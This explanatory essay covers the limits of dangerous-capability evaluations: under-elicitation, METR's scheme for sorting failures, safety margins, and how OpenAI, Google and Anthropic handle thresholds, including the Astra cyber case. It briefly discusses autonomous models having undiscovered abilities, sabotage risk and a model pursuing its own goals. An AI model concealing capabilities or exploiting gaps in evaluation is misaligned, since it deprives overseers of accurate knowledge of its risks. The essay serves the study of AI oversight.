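If a model completes a task without cheating or remembering the answer, it can do at least that much, but a failure does not show the limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish that limit, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might turn a failure into a success.

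Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately isn't enough to show that a model can't do the whole task. A model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part might succeed at the whole task after reading the right instructions.

How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how sensitive the test is. If a test catches 90% of capable models, failing it divides the odds that a model has the ability by ten, which is strong evidence by most standards. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability is therefore too sweeping as a general rule. Their argument works better as a complaint about what testers know, because developers seldom have good evidence of how sensitive their tests are.

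Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could, in principle, rule out misuse of an existing model. Testers would only need to be better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model, which does not require finding the limit of what it can do. Developers have some advantages, since they can test versions that do not refuse and train a model specifically for the dangerous task. But if someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, attackers can do the same. A claim that nobody can get a model to build a weapon therefore depends partly on the developer's computer security, and also on who the attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, whose methods are secret.

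The argument is weaker for a model that might act on its own. Outdoing human attackers is not enough, because the model could use abilities that no tester had discovered. Training it to reveal them works only if people can supply examples, and they cannot supply examples of a kind of attack nobody has thought of yet. Testers can therefore support the claim "no likely attacker will get this out of the model" much better than the claim "the model cannot do this".

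In its safety framework, OpenAI calls the result of any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of dangerous-capability tests is to find an upper bound. It suggests that developers can get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation.

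### METR's way of sorting failures

In 2024, METR published guidelines for producing such an estimate. Testers begin with basic elicitation, which includes training the model to follow instructions and use tools. They then work on a set of practice tasks, look at why the model fails, and sort the failures into three types:

- A spurious failure has an easily fixed cause that says little about the ability. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it stops to wait for a human's approval.
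- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for one task that could cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if the testers tell it to check less, it may make more mistakes elsewhere.

Testers fix or work around every spurious failure on the practice tasks and try to reduce the number of real ones. They can stop when they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the model on a separate set of test tasks and read the record of every attempt that fell short. They count real failures as failures, but if a failure is spurious, they can fix the cause and repeat the attempt, repair the error and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success.

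It isn't always obvious whether a failure is spurious. METR's guidelines suggest that an attentive person without expert knowledge should be able to notice and correct a spurious failure, and that the mistake should recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of a task probably has a bad habit that a little training could change, whereas one that guesses too high as often as too low probably cannot judge difficulty.

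Testers who repair a model's mistakes may end up doing the task for it. METR limits this risk by requiring that the fix for a spurious failure work on nearly any task. Testers may tell the model today's date or how its tools work, because they could put that in every prompt. If the model fails because it lacks a fact that only one task requires, the failure counts as real. This rule is more practical than asking whether a prompt is "reasonable", and it rules out hints that point to the flaw in a particular program.

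METR deliberately makes it harder for testers to lower a score than to raise one. If the score drops a lot after testers exclude or repeat attempts, METR treats the drop as evidence that the testers are gaming the evaluation. Models can succeed for spurious reasons, but METR recommends changing a task and rerunning it only if there is a clear bug or if people who repeat the task find it much easier. Under these rules, testers will sometimes credit a model with an ability it lacks. That bias is sensible if missing a dangerous ability would do far more harm than adding needless safeguards.

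At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they have used is large enough to cover the gains from further elicitation. The guidelines do not say how to calculate the margin, but developers could base it on past gains. When METR improved its set-up for GPT-4, the model's success rate rose from 30% to 38%. A developer that expected a similar gain would treat a score of 15% as 23%, which would put the model over a 20% threshold.

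That calculation would have been useless for Meta's hacking test. Meta reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, but a better set-up raised it to 0.71, and no sensible margin would have been that wide. A margin can cover ordinary improvements only after testers have sorted the failures and fixed the gross faults.

It is hard to know how large a buffer the tests should include. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy required its tests to leave enough room for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to show this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

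METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as described.

The AI Security Institute has a checklist that focuses more on the experiments themselves. Its researchers set a baseline, choose their method of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the model. They look for obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help.

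They also record what did not help, which matters because a team that tries ten sensible improvements without raising the score has some evidence that the model is near its limit. A team that reports only its best score leaves this evidence out. The Institute admits, though, that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, so ten failed improvements on one model may be only weak evidence about the next model.

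### What the EU and the companies require

The EU's Code of Practice addresses the problem most explicitly. It requires elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage. It also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties the margin should cover, but it lets companies choose the size of the margin.

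Companies that sign the code must also give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). What companies have promised in these frameworks therefore matters a great deal.

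Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" and lower alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google says it tries to use suitable scaffolds and computing budgets when it tests models. It acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it does, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative.

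If Google's assessment finds that a model has reached none of its critical levels, Google deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess" the necessary abilities. Google is then concluding from a model's failure that it lacks the ability, with the alert threshold as the main protection against error. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may change the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The change could be a reasonable correction to a test that turned out to be too easy, but it could also let a developer explain away a warning. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to know which had happened.

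Google makes an exception for AI research. It can look at how much its models are speeding up its own work, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research with them. Evidence from everyday use avoids many of the problems with artificial tests, but a developer can't collect it for bioweapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety documentation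 before any leading model continues a major type of training. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer does not have to prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Stelling and colleagues list two other common arguments: that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the ability, and that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm. A developer that doubts its own tests can work on the safeguards and rely on the first argument.

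Anthropic has moved in this direction. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. A model close to a threshold therefore needed more protection even if nobody had shown that it had crossed it. The version that took effect in July 2026 instead calls for "a strong argument" that a model will not lead to catastrophe. When a risk first becomes plausible, the argument may rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to need other evidence, such as how well it monitors the model.

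The newer standard is more flexible but harder to check. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The demand for a strong argument is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if its competitors don't. It does promise to publish regular Risk Reports that explain its reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

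In 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 90% on justifying its elicitation methods as thorough, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, but five companies scored zero. No company scored above 50% on explaining how later improvements to a model would affect its assessment. Eight scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful.

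These grades apply to documents, and a company may test its models better or worse than it promises in its framework. The vague thresholds are still a serious weakness, because a safety margin is a distance from a threshold, and nobody can say how far a model is from "meaningful".

### Decisions near a threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that its new model had crossed the relevant threshold, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. The protections included automatic filters for dangerous conversations and tighter security around the model's weights.

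This was the right way to handle an inconclusive result under a policy that required models to be well below the threshold. The decision does not show that the model was dangerous. It also concerned a model whose scores had been rising, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a surprisingly low score.

It has since become harder to show that a model has not crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that reaching this conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain how it was dealing with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic did not rely solely on its judgment that the model was below the threshold, and published a report on the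 risk of sabotage anyway.

OpenAI faced a similar choice over Astra. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on. On September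 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls. What the company knew at the time justified the early precautions, and later evidence confirmed its suspicion. But the first tests of Astra had produced high scores, which are much easier to act on than low ones. OpenAI was responding to a warning, so we can learn little from this case about whether its tests would miss a capable model that scored low.

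Better evidence would be a model that its developer judged to be below a threshold and later reclassified as above it. No such case appears to be public. Astra doesn't count, because OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the level, and OpenAI settled the question before release. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed AISI's industrial attack doesn't count either, because it was a different checkpoint.

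This isn't very reassuring, because developers have little reason to retest an old model once they have a better one, so an error could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic has admitted that some of its tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. That may be right, but repeating the tests with those techniques would be a better way to find out.

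METR proposes that after an evaluation, a second team try to beat the first team's score, and that later results be used to check whether the safety margin was wide enough. Over time, these checks would help developers estimate how many capable models their tests miss, though this would take a fair number of checks. If outside teams retested 30 models that developers had cleared and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost one in ten.
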